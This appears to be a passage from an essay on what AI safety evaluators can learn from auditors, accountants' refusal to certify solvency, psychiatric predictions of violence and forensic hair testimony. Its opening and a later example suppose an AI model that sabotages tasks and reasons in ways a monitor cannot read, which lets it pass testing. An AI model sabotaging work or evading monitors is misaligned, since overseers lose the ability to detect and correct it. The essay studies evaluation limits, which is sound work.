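AI evaluators could use a similar substitute statement. Suppose a regulator asks whether a developer's monitoring will ever miss a sabotage attempt. The evaluator cannot answer that, but it can report whether it found conditions that cast significant doubt on the monitoring, such as a model that often reasons in ways the monitor cannot read. It can also check whether the developer has a feasible plan to fix the problem.

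### How often the warnings are right

Auditors miss many failures. In *Reward for failure*, Brackley, Jabbour and colleagues examined the last audit reports of the 250 largest publicly traded British companies that went into liquidation between 2010 and 2022. About three in four contained no going-concern warning. Even among the 39 companies that were losing money and owed more than they owned, auditors warned about only 20.

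Lack of evidence seldom seems to have been the reason auditors gave no warning, because they issued a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion or a disclaimer in only eight of the 250 cases. The accountants' institute ICAEW objected that the research neglected the role of company directors and the government's decision to halt audit reform. That is a fair point about who is to blame for the collapses, but it does not explain why auditors didn't warn of them. A better defence is that some companies failed because of events after the audit. The study also covers only companies that collapsed, so it cannot show how many false alarms auditors would have raised by warning more freely.

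In *Accountability under pressure*, Bosman identified 572 bankruptcies between 2012 and 2020 among Dutch organisations required to have an audit. Only 62 of these organisations had filed an audit opinion for the year before they went bankrupt, and 39 of those opinions (63 percent) contained no warning.

However, 92 percent of the 2,716 warnings that Dutch auditors issued for the years 2012 to 2018 were not followed by a bankruptcy within 36 months of the date of the accounts. That does not make the warnings wrong, since an auditor who reports significant doubt has not predicted failure, and some companies probably survived by refinancing. The warnings were also informative. About 0.74 percent of companies with a warning went bankrupt within 12 months of the date of the accounts, roughly 25 times the rate of 0.03 percent for companies without one, although the two figures cover slightly different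 years.

Auditors sometimes worry that a warning will destroy a company by frightening its lenders. Bosman considers this fear exaggerated, given how many companies survive a warning. But it is impossible to tell from the figures whether some of the companies that failed would have lasted without one.

Warning more often does not always help. *There's No Place Like Home* compared American auditors outside the four largest firms and found that those in states where going-concern warnings were common were more likely to issue them. These auditors raised more false alarms but did not miss fewer failures. AI evaluators therefore have a reason to record whether their warnings prove correct, since an increase in warnings could reflect either better detection or greater caution.

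The Dutch study also shows how a warning can fail to reach the public. In June 2014, Deloitte privately warned the managers of the clothing company Mexx that the company might not survive. Mexx then filed only unaudited accounts for 2013 in the public register before going bankrupt in March 2015. Bosman therefore treats a late or missing report as a warning sign. A regulator could do the same when a developer announces an outside evaluation and no report appears.

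British ministers promised stronger audit rules after the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018. They dropped the plan in January 2026, saying it would cost companies too much. Investor and business groups replied that more companies would now collapse without adequate warning, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Groups Warn Axing Audit Reform Risks More Corporate Collapses* (2026).

### What readers think an audit promises

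Many people overestimate what auditors promise. Accountants call this the expectation gap, and the professional body ACCA divides it into three parts. A knowledge gap exists when people misunderstand what auditors do, a performance gap when auditors fail to follow their own standards, and an evolution gap when the public wants audits to cover more than they now do. ACCA recommends a separate remedy for each. Clearer wording can help with misunderstanding, but it would not help investors whose auditor overlooked obvious signs of trouble.

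Clearer wording has a mixed record even at preventing misunderstanding. Until 1993, British auditors used a short report. *The expanded audit report* (1997) found that auditors and readers of the short version disagreed significantly on 14 of 18 points about audits. Readers' perceptions changed when they received a longer version with more explanation.

*The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (2012) reports a later, less encouraging experiment with German auditors and readers of accounts. Some participants saw a report with the explanations that international standards required, and others saw only the opinion. The explanations did not narrow the gap between the two groups' views of what auditors are responsible for, although the groups largely agreed about managers' responsibilities and how reliable the accounts were.

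Teaching readers about audits separately may work better. *Audit expectation gap* (Fadzly and Ahmad, 2004) describes a Malaysian experiment in which reading material about audits corrected some of investors' misconceptions. But people in an experiment read what the researchers give them, and most investors will never look for such material.

Readers also have trouble judging how much levels of assurance differ. In *Managing Expectations* (2025), MBA students and experienced auditors judged sustainability information with either reasonable or limited assurance. The students understood that limited assurance was weaker, but they lowered their confidence by less than the auditors did, so the gap between the two groups was larger for limited assurance. Readers could make the same mistake with the four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI audits, and they would be most likely to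 trust an audit too much at the lowest level.

An evaluator should therefore not assume that publishing a list of declined judgments will make regulators understand its reports correctly. It could state the relevant limit in the same sentence as each conclusion, and test the wording on officials before using it. For instance, it could show them the sentence "we found no sabotage in 300 simulated tasks" and ask whether the model might still sabotage one task in 200. The right answer is yes, because a model with that sabotage rate would pass all 300 tasks about 22 percent of the time.

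## The American accountants' ban on solvency assurance

In 1988 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national body, told its members not to give anyone any form of assurance that a company is solvent. This is the closest precedent for a list of safety questions that AI evaluators should decline to answer. The AICPA published the ban, applied it to everyone who might ask, gave its reasons and set out what accountants could offer instead.

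### Why lenders wanted a letter

In a leveraged buyout, investors buy a company mostly with borrowed money, and the company itself has to repay the loan. Suppose a company has assets worth $100 million and owes its suppliers $20 million. Investors buy it for $80 million, all of it borrowed against those assets. The money goes to the old shareholders, so the company now owes $100 million and has received nothing. If the assets later turn out to be worth only $70 million, the lender takes all of it and the suppliers get nothing, whereas without the buyout they could have been paid in full.

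American law gives the suppliers a remedy. Even if nobody intended fraud, a court can treat the loan as a "fraudulent transfer" if the company got too little in return and the deal left it insolvent, short of capital or unable to pay its future debts. The court can then cancel the lender's claim or put it behind the suppliers' claims. In the 1980s, federal law allowed such challenges for up to a year after the deal, and some states allowed up to six years.

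Before releasing the money, lenders therefore asked accountants to vouch for the borrower's solvency. The AICPA responded with an interpretation of its standards, *Responding to requests for reports on matters relating to solvency*, and a pamphlet, *CPAs Should Not Issue Solvency Letters* (1988).

### What accountants may not say

The PCAOB's *AT Section 9101* reproduces the interpretation, as later revised, for accountants who work under the rules of the PCAOB, the American regulator of public-company auditors. An accountant may not give assurance that a company:

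- is not insolvent when it takes on the debt and would not become insolvent as a result;
- does not have unreasonably small capital;
- can pay its debts as they fall due.

These statements closely follow the tests in the federal Bankruptcy Code. A lender with all three in writing would have an accountant's assurance on each point a court would later have to decide.

The ban also covers equivalent wording. For example, a lender cannot ask the accountant to confirm that the "fair salable value of assets exceeds liabilities", which is one way to define solvency. The ban applies to full examinations and to weaker forms of assurance, namely more limited reviews and reports on a few specified checks. A footnote extends it to all requests for assurance about solvency, not only those from lenders.

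An AI evaluator that refused only to use the word "safe" would soon be asked to call a model "acceptably mitigated" instead. The AICPA's wording also covers equivalent phrases, although someone still has to judge which ones qualify.

### Why solvency failed the test

Accountants may give assurance only on something they can measure against suitable criteria. The standards require such criteria to have four attributes: objectivity, measurability, completeness and relevance. The AICPA did not apply these to solvency one at a time, but it is easy to see how a solvency test could fail each of them:

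| Attribute | What it requires | How a solvency test could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | Freedom from bias | The borrower picks whichever definition of solvency it can meet |
| Measurability | Reasonably consistent measurements | With debts of $100 million, one accountant values the assets at $90 million and another at $110 million |
| Completeness | No omission of factors that would change the conclusion | The test does not settle whether to count a tax saving that depends on the deal |
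| Relevance | A connection to the subject | The test uses what the company paid for its assets, when the lender needs to know what they would fetch now |

The AICPA argued more generally that accountants would reach different answers about solvency. The Bankruptcy Code and state laws define it differently, courts interpret those definitions, and accounting has no clear definition of its own. The AICPA added that lenders were really asking about legal issues, which accountants generally cannot evaluate.

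The ban exists because accountants lack an agreed definition to apply. The difficulty of predicting the future does not explain it, since part of the first barred statement concerns the company's position on the day it borrows, and accountants may examine financial forecasts. Lawmakers can sometimes supply a definition. European rules specify how insurers must calculate the capital they need, so auditors can check the calculation. CPA Ireland's *Guidance for Auditors of Insurance Undertakings in Ireland* (2016) covers auditors who give reasonable assurance on parts of insurers' solvency reports. An AI regulator that wanted an evaluator to reconsider a refusal could try to write similarly precise criteria.

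Precise criteria may cover only part of what people want to know. AT Section 9101 also deals with defence contractors, who fill in a yearly questionnaire about their ethics programmes. An accountant may give an opinion on whether a contractor had the programmes it described, because the questionnaire and its instructions provide the criteria. But the accountant must expressly disclaim in the report any opinion on whether employees obeyed the ethics code or the contractor obeyed procurement law.

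### What accountants may offer instead

An accountant can still help a lender judge the borrower. The AICPA allows audits and reviews of past accounts, as well as work on forecasts and on "pro forma" figures, which show what the accounts would have looked like had the deal already happened. Some of these services require a good knowledge of the company's bookkeeping and controls, which accountants usually get by auditing its latest annual accounts.

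The accountant can also carry out agreed-upon procedures. The client and the lender choose the checks, and the accountant does them and reports the findings without drawing an overall conclusion. For instance, they might ask the accountant to check the 50 largest sums customers owe the company against the invoices. The accountant might report that 48 matched and that two were too high by a total of $30,000. The lender then decides whether checking 50 was enough and whether $30,000 matters.

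The interpretation requires the accountant's report on such procedures to state:

- that someone requested the work in connection with a financing, without mentioning any solvency terms in the loan agreement;
- that the accountant makes no representations on questions of legal interpretation;
- that the accountant gives no assurance about the borrower's solvency, the adequacy of its capital or its ability to pay its debts;
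- that the procedures do not replace any further inquiries the lender should make;
- where relevant, that an accountant has audited recent accounts but nobody has audited any later period;
- that the work did not cover the days between the cutoff date in the loan agreement and the date of the report.

The AICPA also suggested giving the client a draft report before starting work, so that the lender could see what it would receive and change the procedures or the loan agreement in time. This is a sensible precaution for any evaluator whose report someone else will need to close a deal or approve a release, because an unwelcome refusal is easier to handle early.

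The AICPA has since revised the rules for agreed-upon procedures, and *Update on Standards for Attestation Engagements* (Glynn, 2023) lists them under a newer standard. Current reports may therefore differ in detail from the version in AT Section 9101.

Regulators sometimes ask to see the accountant's working papers as well as the report. AT Section 9101 includes model letters for these requests. In them, the accountant warns that the work might have missed a material problem, was not designed for the regulator's purposes and should not replace the regulator's own inquiries. The accountant also declines to make a legal determination of whether the company complied with its obligations, but the regulator can still get a great deal of evidence from the working papers.

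### The exception for contested proceedings

In 1990 the AICPA clarified that accountants may give an expert opinion on solvency in a legal or regulatory dispute. Each side in the dispute can examine and challenge the accountant's definition of solvency and the criteria used to apply it. A lender who receives a letter about solvency, or anyone else who later relies on it, may not have that chance.

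For example, the Florida housebuilder TOUSA borrowed $500 million in July 2007 and went bankrupt six months later. Its creditors then asked a court to undo the loans. In the ruling, *Official Committee of Unsecured Creditors of Tousa, Inc. v. Citicorp North America*, the judge relied on Kevin Clancy, a certified public accountant who testified for the creditors. Clancy calculated that just before the deal the parent company's debts exceeded the fair value of its assets by $360 million. Its two main subsidiaries were short by $122 million and $58 million.

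An expert for the lenders' side argued that Clancy should have counted money passed among TOUSA's companies as assets or debts. The judge found Clancy's treatment reasonable and noted that the alternative would have made the two subsidiaries look even more insolvent. The lenders' side also attacked the land values, which Clancy had taken from a property expert who gave no value to some land that a buyer might have wanted to hold for later. An accountant on the lenders' side conceded before the trial that he would not dispute Clancy's conclusions if the land values were right, which showed the judge that the land values were the most important assumption.

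The exception covers proceedings before a "trier of fact", which the AICPA defined to include regulatory bodies and government authorities as well as courts and arbitrators. However, a regulator can get an opinion on solvency only if there is a formal proceeding, or the prospect of one, to resolve a dispute between at least two parties.

An AI evaluator under the same rule could therefore testify to things it would refuse to put in a report. Suppose the FRONTIER Act passed, the Secretary of Commerce suspended a model and the developer demanded a hearing. An evaluator could testify that the model was too dangerous by a stated standard, such as having more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to 1,000 deaths. The developer's lawyers could challenge the standard, the tests or the estimate, and the Secretary's lawyers could defend them.

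It is less clear how the rule would apply to an expert whom the European Commission appoints under Article 92 of the AI Act, because the Commission may be gathering information and not yet be in dispute with the developer. The AICPA's exception covers potential proceedings, but its reasoning would require the developer to have a real chance to challenge the expert's criteria. Until it is clear that the developer would have that chance, the expert would do better to report measurements.

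Even a full hearing might not provide the protection the AICPA intended. If a developer kept crucial evidence secret, the other side could not test an opinion based on it. The people a model might harm would probably not be represented, so if the regulator and the developer both wanted the model released, nobody would challenge a lenient standard. The solvency exception also deals only with disputed criteria. Cross-examination can help a regulator choose a definition of deception, but it cannot supply the evidence that AI evaluators often lack.

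### Who sold solvency opinions instead

Lenders still wanted someone to vouch for borrowers, and valuation firms and investment banks were free to do it. *Solvency Opinions* (2021), from one such firm, Houlihan Capital, describes a letter in which an independent expert gives an opinion on whether a borrower can remain solvent under the new debt and whether it can pay what it owes on time. Accountants may not give assurance on either point. The firm advertises the letter as evidence of good faith and a way to reduce the risk of liability if the borrower goes bankrupt.

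Company directors have their own reason to buy a solvency opinion. *Protecting Directors When Firms Fail Post-Merger* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) explains that directors may rely on outside experts when judging solvency. An opinion can therefore protect them even if it later proves wrong, which gives them less reason to look for the strictest expert.

The 2007 buyout of the Tribune Company, which owned the *Chicago Tribune* and the *Los Angeles Times*, shows how badly this can go. The account comes from *In re Tribune Company Fraudulent Conveyance Litigation* (2021), in which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit assumed for the appeal that the allegations made on behalf of Tribune's creditors were true.

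In February 2007 Tribune hired the valuation firm Duff & Phelps to provide the solvency opinion it needed to get its loans. The firm found that it could call Tribune solvent only by counting about $1 billion in expected tax savings, and decided that counting them would be improper. On 1 April it instead provided a "viability opinion", which counted the tax savings and concluded that Tribune's assets would be worth more than its debts after the buyout. The opinion "expressly disclaimed" being a solvency opinion, according to Jones Day's *Second Circuit Adopts Control Test for Imputation of Fraudulent Intent* (2021). Tribune's board approved the buyout.

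Duff & Phelps had refused to use the label but still gave a very similar conclusion. An accountant could not have done this, because the AICPA also bans equivalent wording, including assurance that a company's assets exceed its liabilities. A substitute statement should therefore cover less, as a report on 50 invoices does, and not just use a different name.

Tribune's lenders still required a solvency opinion. Another firm, Houlihan Lokey, had declined to bid for the work. On 11 April, ten days after the viability opinion, Tribune hired Valuation Research Company (VRC), which agreed to use a non-standard method and charged $1.5 million, its highest fee ever for such work. VRC gave a favourable opinion on each of the buyout's two stages. It had hesitated over the second because Tribune seemed unable to repay its debts without new loans. Tribune's managers told VRC that the bank Morgan Stanley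 thought Tribune could get the loans, but Morgan Stanley had reached no such conclusion.

Analyses by two of Tribune's advisers, Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, showed that the second stage would leave the company insolvent by more than $1.4 billion. Neither adviser tried to stop the deal, and each collected a $12.5 million success fee. Tribune filed for bankruptcy in December 2008, less than a year after the second stage closed. Morgan Lewis' *Tribune Lessons Learned and Relearned* (2022) summarizes the allegations that one firm refused to give a solvency opinion and another "redefined solvency" to give one.

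TOUSA's lenders had also demanded a solvency opinion. According to Mondaq's *In re TOUSA, Inc. Implications for Solvency Opinion Providers*, the court found that the consulting firm AlixPartners would earn $2 million if it concluded that TOUSA was solvent, but only its time charges and costs, about half as much, if it did not. TOUSA finished hiring AlixPartners on 15 June 2007, and within five days the firm indicated that it expected to reach a favourable opinion. Some of TOUSA's bonds were trading at as little as 48 cents on the dollar when it took the loans.

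The court criticised AlixPartners for relying on the managers' forecasts without checking how accurate their earlier ones were. The Mondaq article responds that this is standard practice, since clients do not pay such firms to audit forecasts. That may be a fair defence of AlixPartners, but it makes solvency opinions in general look weaker. The article also says the fee arrangement was unusual and probably not what AlixPartners intended.

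Despite the opinion, the court ruled in October 2009 that TOUSA had been insolvent both before and after the loans, and that the lenders should have known. It cancelled their security and ordered them to return what they had received. A higher court overturned the ruling in 2011, but an appeals court restored its main findings in 2012.

Two notorious cases show that a client can easily get around careful firms' refusal when it needs only one signature and can pick who signs. They do not establish how often solvency opinions are wrong, because creditors have no reason to sue over an opinion on a company that survives, and both companies were in industries already in decline when the financial crisis arrived.

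They also don't prove that the AICPA should have let accountants give these opinions. Accountants would have faced the same clients and the same unclear definitions, and some would probably have signed too. But letting them answer might have stopped some bad deals. In Canada, where the AICPA's rule does not apply, the $50 billion buyout of Bell Canada depended in 2008 on accountants' view of its solvency. *DePrizio Doctrine and AIG* (Skeptical Texas CPA, 2008), a blog post, quotes a press report that the accountants could not conclude the company would be solvent after the buyout. The deal collapsed that December. Accountants who refuse every such request cannot warn about a particular company this way, because they would also refuse if the company were sound.

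### Whether the ban still stands

The AICPA carried the ban into its current attestation standards. The Tax Adviser's *Third-party verification requests* (2018) cites it as the first interpretation of section 105 and gives the same main reason as in 1988, that insolvency is a question of law. In May 2021, CPAI's *Third Party Verification Letters*, from the AICPA's liability insurance programme, still described comments on solvency as "specifically prohibited". Non-accountants still sell solvency opinions. Houlihan Capital's *Solvency Compendium* (2026) advertises the firm's opinions alongside a collection of court cases.

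Many requests today involve transactions much smaller than a buyout. Mortgage lenders ask self-employed borrowers' accountants to confirm that a business will survive if its owner withdraws money for a down payment. CPAI's sample reply confirms only that the accountant prepared the client's tax return from information the client provided, and states that the accountant did not verify that information or assess the client's creditworthiness.

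Accountants also benefit from refusing. CPAI warns that the lender will keep the letter on file and may sue the accountant if the borrower defaults. It advises that, from a risk control perspective, the best response is "no response". This advice protects accountants but gives the lender nothing. The 1988 interpretation is easier to defend as a service to the public because it describes what lenders can have instead.

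The law required the US Department of Agriculture's Farm Service Agency to obtain a "certification" about people who received certain farm payments. Accountants did not want to use that word, but one told the AICPA that refusing to sign would cost clients thousands of dollars and that those clients would leave. The Tax Adviser's *CPAs and Comfort Letters* (2013) recounts how an AICPA working group agreed on a definition of "certification" that satisfied the agency and let accountants sign within professional standards. But anyone who sees the word without the definition may still overestimate what the accountant checked.

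Borrowers also shop around within the profession. Insight Magazine reported in 2019 that some mortgage brokers had suggested clients look for a "more cooperative" accountant. An accountant who gives the assurance risks sanctions or the loss of a licence, while a valuation firm that gives the same opinion breaks no accounting rule. AI evaluators do not yet need a licence, so no comparable penalty would stop a developer from finding a more cooperative evaluator.

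## Psychiatrists asked to predict violence in court

In 1978, two psychiatrists told a Texas jury that Thomas Barefoot, a murderer neither had met, would be violent again. They risked much less than an accountant, who can lose a licence after vouching for a company's solvency. The American Psychiatric Association later told the US Supreme Court that most such predictions are wrong. The court allowed them anyway, partly because some psychiatrists were still willing to make them.

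### A question without criteria

A Texas jury convicted Barefoot of killing a police officer. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), state law then required the same jury to answer two more questions at a separate hearing, and he would be sentenced to death if it answered yes to both. The first was whether he had killed deliberately, which the conviction had all but settled. The second was whether there was "a probability" that he would commit more criminal violence and be "a continuing threat to society".

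The law did not specify how likely or serious the violence had to be, or over what period. *Probability of Criminal Acts of Violence* (Reidy, Sorensen and Cunningham, 2013) reports that courts in Texas, and in Oregon, which copied the question, let jurors consider the danger to people outside prison, regardless of how long the defendant would stay in prison. Two psychiatrists could therefore agree on every fact about Barefoot and still answer differently.

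The prosecutors called two psychiatrists, John Holbrook and James Grigson. Barefoot had four earlier convictions, two for drugs and two for unlawfully possessing guns, and none for violence. The prosecutors described these in a long hypothetical question, along with his bad reputation in several towns, an escape from jail and the murder itself. Both psychiatrists diagnosed Barefoot as a sociopath. Holbrook testified "within reasonable psychiatric certainty" that there was a probability of further violence. Grigson put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute", whether Barefoot was in prison or free. The jury took an hour to answer yes to both of the questions put to it.

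### The Association's brief and the court's reply

The Association filed a brief supporting Barefoot. Its best estimate was that psychiatrists are wrong in two out of three predictions of long-term violence. It also argued that psychiatrists have no special skill at making these predictions, since a layperson with the right statistics could do at least as well. An Association task force said in a draft report that such predictions were unreliable even after a thorough examination, so examining Barefoot would have fixed only part of the problem.

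The psychologist John Monahan had reached much the same figure in a review of the research. His figure covered people in institutions who had a diagnosed mental illness and had been violent before, so it may not have applied to someone like Barefoot. It also counted only predictions of violence, not predictions that someone would be safe.

The Supreme Court upheld the death sentence by six votes to three. Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, argued that the court already allowed jurors to predict danger without expert help, so it made little sense to bar psychiatrists from doing the same. Judges and parole boards routinely make similar predictions. The Association did not claim that psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time", and the defence could expose a bad prediction through cross-examination and its own experts. White also noted that some doctors openly disagreed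 with the Association.

Justice Harry Blackmun replied in dissent that jurors could hardly separate good predictions from bad if the experts could not. Courts almost always excluded lie-detector results, although an experienced examiner was right 80 to 90 percent of the time. Psychiatrists who predicted violence to commit a patient to hospital usually made short-term predictions, which were more accurate, and they could change their minds later, whereas nobody could correct a mistake after an execution. Blackmun also quoted Grigson telling a magazine that anyone off the street would say the same things, but that "the jurors feel a little better when a psychiatrist says it".

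One of Blackmun's arguments was weaker. He quoted two scholars who thought it absurd to call a judgment "expert" if it was less accurate than a coin flip. But if one person in ten becomes violent, someone who labels people dangerous by flipping a coin will be right about one in ten of those they label. An expert who is right about one in three knows something useful. That expert is still wrong about most of the people they call dangerous, and Texas prosecutors had to prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt.

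### Cross-examination at two trials

Barefoot's lawyer cross-examined the psychiatrists about studies showing that such predictions were unreliable. Holbrook knew many of the studies and disagreed with them. Grigson was unfamiliar with most of them, and told the jury that only a "small minority group" accepted their conclusions and that the Association did not. The Association later contradicted him in its brief, but nobody had done so in front of the jury because the defence called no expert. Texas law offered poor defendants $500 for investigation and expert testimony combined.

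In 1985, the Supreme Court ruled in *Ake v. Oklahoma* that states had to pay for a defence psychiatrist for poor defendants in such cases (*Coping With the Ethical Conundra of Forensic Psychiatry*). A well-prepared defence could do much better than Barefoot's. *Burying Dr. Death* (Zaitchik, 1990) describes the Colorado trial of Frank Orona, another convicted murderer whom Grigson called a sociopath without examining him.

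Orona's lawyer, Terri Brake, got a court order for two letters in which the Association had reprimanded Grigson, in 1980 and 1982. She asked him whether he followed the Association's ethics code, and he said he did, except where it conflicted with his religion or the law. When he claimed that the Supreme Court had found him right, she replied that it had only let him testify. A psychiatrist and three sociologists then attacked his prediction. The jury could not agree, which in Colorado meant a life sentence.

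The public defender's office told Zaitchik that the jurors had not believed "a word" Grigson said. It also reported that they had split about evenly, so roughly half apparently wanted a death sentence anyway. White was right that cross-examination can discredit a weak prediction, but discrediting Grigson at this trial took a team of experts and the Association's reprimands. This gives AI evaluators a reason to publish a list of judgments they decline to make, even if they cannot enforce it, because a lawyer could read the list aloud to any evaluator who testified that a model was safe.

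### What the prisoners went on to do

Zaitchik asked Grigson about people he had said would kill again but who had not. Grigson answered that they needed to be realistic about time, and said, "We'll see." Researchers have since followed such prisoners for many years.

The main test of experts' own predictions is *Deadly Speculation* (2004), a study of 155 Texas prisoners whom prosecution experts had called dangerous. The Texas Defender Service, a nonprofit that represents prisoners on death row, conducted it with help from the psychologist John Edens. Eight of the 155 (5 percent) later committed an assault that caused an injury needing more than first aid. None killed again, according to the Death Penalty Information Center.

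Strict confinement on death row may have prevented some violence. But 48 of the prisoners had their sentences reduced, and they had served nearly 22 years on average. Reidy and colleagues found that two of these 48, about 4 percent, committed a serious assault.

The rate would be higher if it included fist fights and other minor violence, which a juror might reasonably count. *Improbable Predictions at Capital Sentencing* (Cunningham and Sorensen, 2010) defends the narrower measure, arguing that execution could be a proportionate way to prevent serious violence but not minor violence.

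Even a 95 percent error rate does not prove that the predictions were worthless, because the prisoners whom experts called dangerous might still have been more violent than others. Marquart, Ekland-Olson and Sorensen (1989), in *Gazing into the Crystal Ball*, tested this for juries. They compared Texas prisoners who had left death row with murderers who got life sentences because the jury had not found them dangerous. Reidy and colleagues list the results alongside those of a 2009 study of federal prisoners, and made a similar comparison in Oregon:

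| Prisoners | Average follow-up | Violent among those juries called dangerous | Violent among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 6 to 7 years | 5.5% of 90 | 7.5% of 107 |
| Federal | About 6 years | 5.9% of 34 | 5.3% of 38 |
| Oregon | 15 years | About 10% | About 10% |

The Texas and federal figures cover serious assaults, while most of the assaults in Oregon caused little or no injury. In all three groups, the prisoners whom juries had called dangerous were about as violent as the rest, though the numbers are too small to rule out a modest difference. Marquart and colleagues found a hint of a difference among prisoners serving life, where four of the 19 whom juries had called dangerous were violent, compared with ten of the 85 they had not.

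Two of the 92 prisoners who had left death row in Texas killed again, one in prison and one after release. A Texas court had overturned the death sentence of the man who killed in prison because it found too little evidence that he would be dangerous. The psychiatrist James Grigson had predicted that Randall Dale Adams would kill again. Adams later went free, and by 1989 it was widely accepted that he had not committed the original murder.

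### Estimates in place of yes or no

Psychologists have since developed a more careful way to answer. The expert starts with a base rate, the share of similar prisoners who commit a particular kind of violence over a particular period. They then adjust it for features that were associated with violence in past records. Cunningham and Sorensen list several, including youth, little education, an earlier prison term and gang membership.

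*Using Base Rates and Correlational Data to Supplement Clinical Risk Assessments* (2013) draws on the records of nearly 2,000 imprisoned capital murderers and uses logistic regression, a statistical method in which each feature multiplies the odds of violence by a fixed amount. Suppose 5 percent of such prisoners commit a serious assault, giving odds of 5 to 95. If youth and gang membership each doubled the odds, a young gang member's odds would be 20 to 95, or a 17 percent chance. An expert who called every young gang member in this group dangerous would be wrong about five in six of them.

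An expert who reports the 17 percent risk, with a range to show how uncertain it is, leaves the jury to decide whether that risk justifies an execution. Psychiatric training does not help with that decision, which is about how much risk is acceptable.

Such estimates work well for showing how rare serious violence is, but there is much less evidence that they can identify the few people who will commit it. Cunningham and Sorensen report that several tools that can forecast violence in the community, including the HCR-20 and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, do not reliably predict serious violence in American prisons. A diagnosis of sociopathy, which Holbrook and Grigson both gave, does not reliably predict it either. *Correlates and Actuarial Models of Assaultive Prison Misconduct Among Violence-Predicted Capital Offenders* (2011) found that youth and an earlier arrest for a violent crime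 were associated with misconduct among 111 former death-row prisoners, but it counted all "potentially" violent infractions, not just serious assaults.

Cunningham's own record is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it first appears. As a defence expert, he had assessed defendants or testified about the risk of prison violence, and each time he concluded that serious violence was improbable. He and Sorensen traced 73 of these defendants over an average of 4.4 years and found one attempted serious assault and none completed. However, only six of the 23 state prison systems they asked supplied records. By the rule of three, zero completed assaults among 73 people is also compatible with a true rate of up to 4 percent. Because serious violence is so rare, anyone who predicted "no" for every prisoner would have done about as well.

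Better methods changed what professionals objected to. In a later case, the American Psychological Association, a separate body, contrasted estimates based on group statistics with predictions based on intuition, and did not oppose all risk assessment in death-penalty trials. AI evaluators could narrow a refusal in the same way once they have a tested method.

Statistical methods leave open which features an expert may use. The Texas Defender Service found at least seven death-row cases in which a psychologist, Walter Quijano, had testified that belonging to a racial minority made a defendant more dangerous. Even if a study found such a correlation, a court would still have to decide whether it was fair to count race against a defendant.

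### The Goldwater rule

Psychiatrists also have a rule about commenting on public figures. In 1964 a magazine asked psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for office, and many who had never examined him said no. The American Psychiatric Association's *The Principles of Medical Ethics* (2013) contains the Goldwater rule, under which it is unethical for psychiatrists to give a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and have permission to speak. They may instead discuss psychiatric questions in general. Blackmun quoted the rule's examination requirement in arguing against the testimony in Barefoot's case.

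Critics mainly object that the rule silences people with relevant knowledge when the public may need it most. A president's speeches and decisions over many years could reveal more than an hour's interview, in which the president can put on an act. Defenders reply that psychiatrists might pass off political opinions as medical ones, and that a public diagnosis can harm someone who never agreed to it.

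The critics have a point about evidence. A sound opinion does not always require an examination, and an examination is not always enough, as the Association argued in Barefoot's case. An AI evaluator's list should therefore specify the evidence each conclusion needs, rather than require one form of access before the evaluator can say anything. Otherwise, an evaluator without access to a model could not mention published proof that the model had helped someone plan an attack.

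### Expelled but still testifying

The Association expelled Grigson in 1995, 17 years after Barefoot's trial. Beil reported in *Groups expel psychiatrist known for murder cases* that it expelled him for diagnosing people without examining them and for claiming in court that he could predict violence with 100 percent certainty. One Texas colleague called the expulsion "incomprehensible" and argued that the accuracy of predictions was an academic question, not an ethical one. Grigson kept his medical licence and, according to Wikipedia's *James Grigson*, testified in 57 cases after the expulsion.

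The Association could take away a credential, but prosecutors needed only one licensed psychiatrist willing to testify. White had also used such psychiatrists to argue against the Association, because their disagreement made its position look like one side of a debate. A regulator could treat AI evaluators the same way. If three evaluators declined to call a model safe and a fourth agreed to, the regulator might conclude that the question could be answered and that the fourth was better at answering it.

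*Their Futures, So Full of Dread* (Perlin, 2024) describes the ruling as the most criticised criminal procedure decision in modern history. But even if every psychiatrist had refused to testify, Texas jurors would still have had to predict whether the defendant would be violent, with no sign that they could do it well. A refusal would have kept jurors from mistaking a guess for medical knowledge, but only lawmakers could remove the requirement to predict. In 2013 Texas and Oregon were the only states that required juries to make this prediction before passing a death sentence.

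## Statements that forensic experts may not make in court

The psychiatrists who predicted violence for Texas prosecutors defied their professional association. Nearly all of the FBI's hair examiners overstated their evidence without defying anyone, and for 25 years the FBI ran courses that taught some of the same flawed phrases to state and local examiners.

FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with a suspect's hair under a microscope. The FBI agreed to review their cases from before 2000 after three men were exonerated whom flawed hair testimony had helped to convict. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) worked on the review and announced the first results jointly with the government. According to NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015), the FBI had by then examined about 500 of nearly 3,000 cases. Examiners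 had testified against a defendant at trial in 268 of them, and 257 of those transcripts (96 percent) contained erroneous statements. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and the FBI found errors in 33 of their cases. Nine had already been executed. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made such errors in testimony or written reports.

Wisconsin Watch (2017) explained that some examiners had told juries a hair could only have come from one particular person. Others had put a number on the chance of a coincidental match. An examiner might say it was one in 10,000, without any data on how often different people's hair looks alike.

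The 96 percent figure is the share of transcripts with an overstatement, and many of those defendants may have been guilty. But hair evidence also helped convict innocent people. NACDL cites Innocence Project data showing that faulty hair evidence contributed to 74 of 329 convictions later overturned by DNA tests. An FBI specialist testified that a hair on a rape victim's nightgown was "consistent with" the hair of Kirk Odom, who spent decades in prison. DNA tests later showed that the hair was not his.

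### The Justice Department's barred statements

The US Department of Justice, which includes the FBI, has since published documents that each set out the conclusions its examiners may give and the claims they may not make. Its index of these documents, titled *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports*, listed 17 in force in January 2026, for fields ranging from DNA to tyre marks. The newest took effect in May 2024.

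The Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Hair Discipline* (2020) has been in force since March 2021. An examiner may say that a person is "included" as a possible source of a hair only if they also explain that the hair could have come from other people. The Department adds that hair comparison is "not a basis for source identification".

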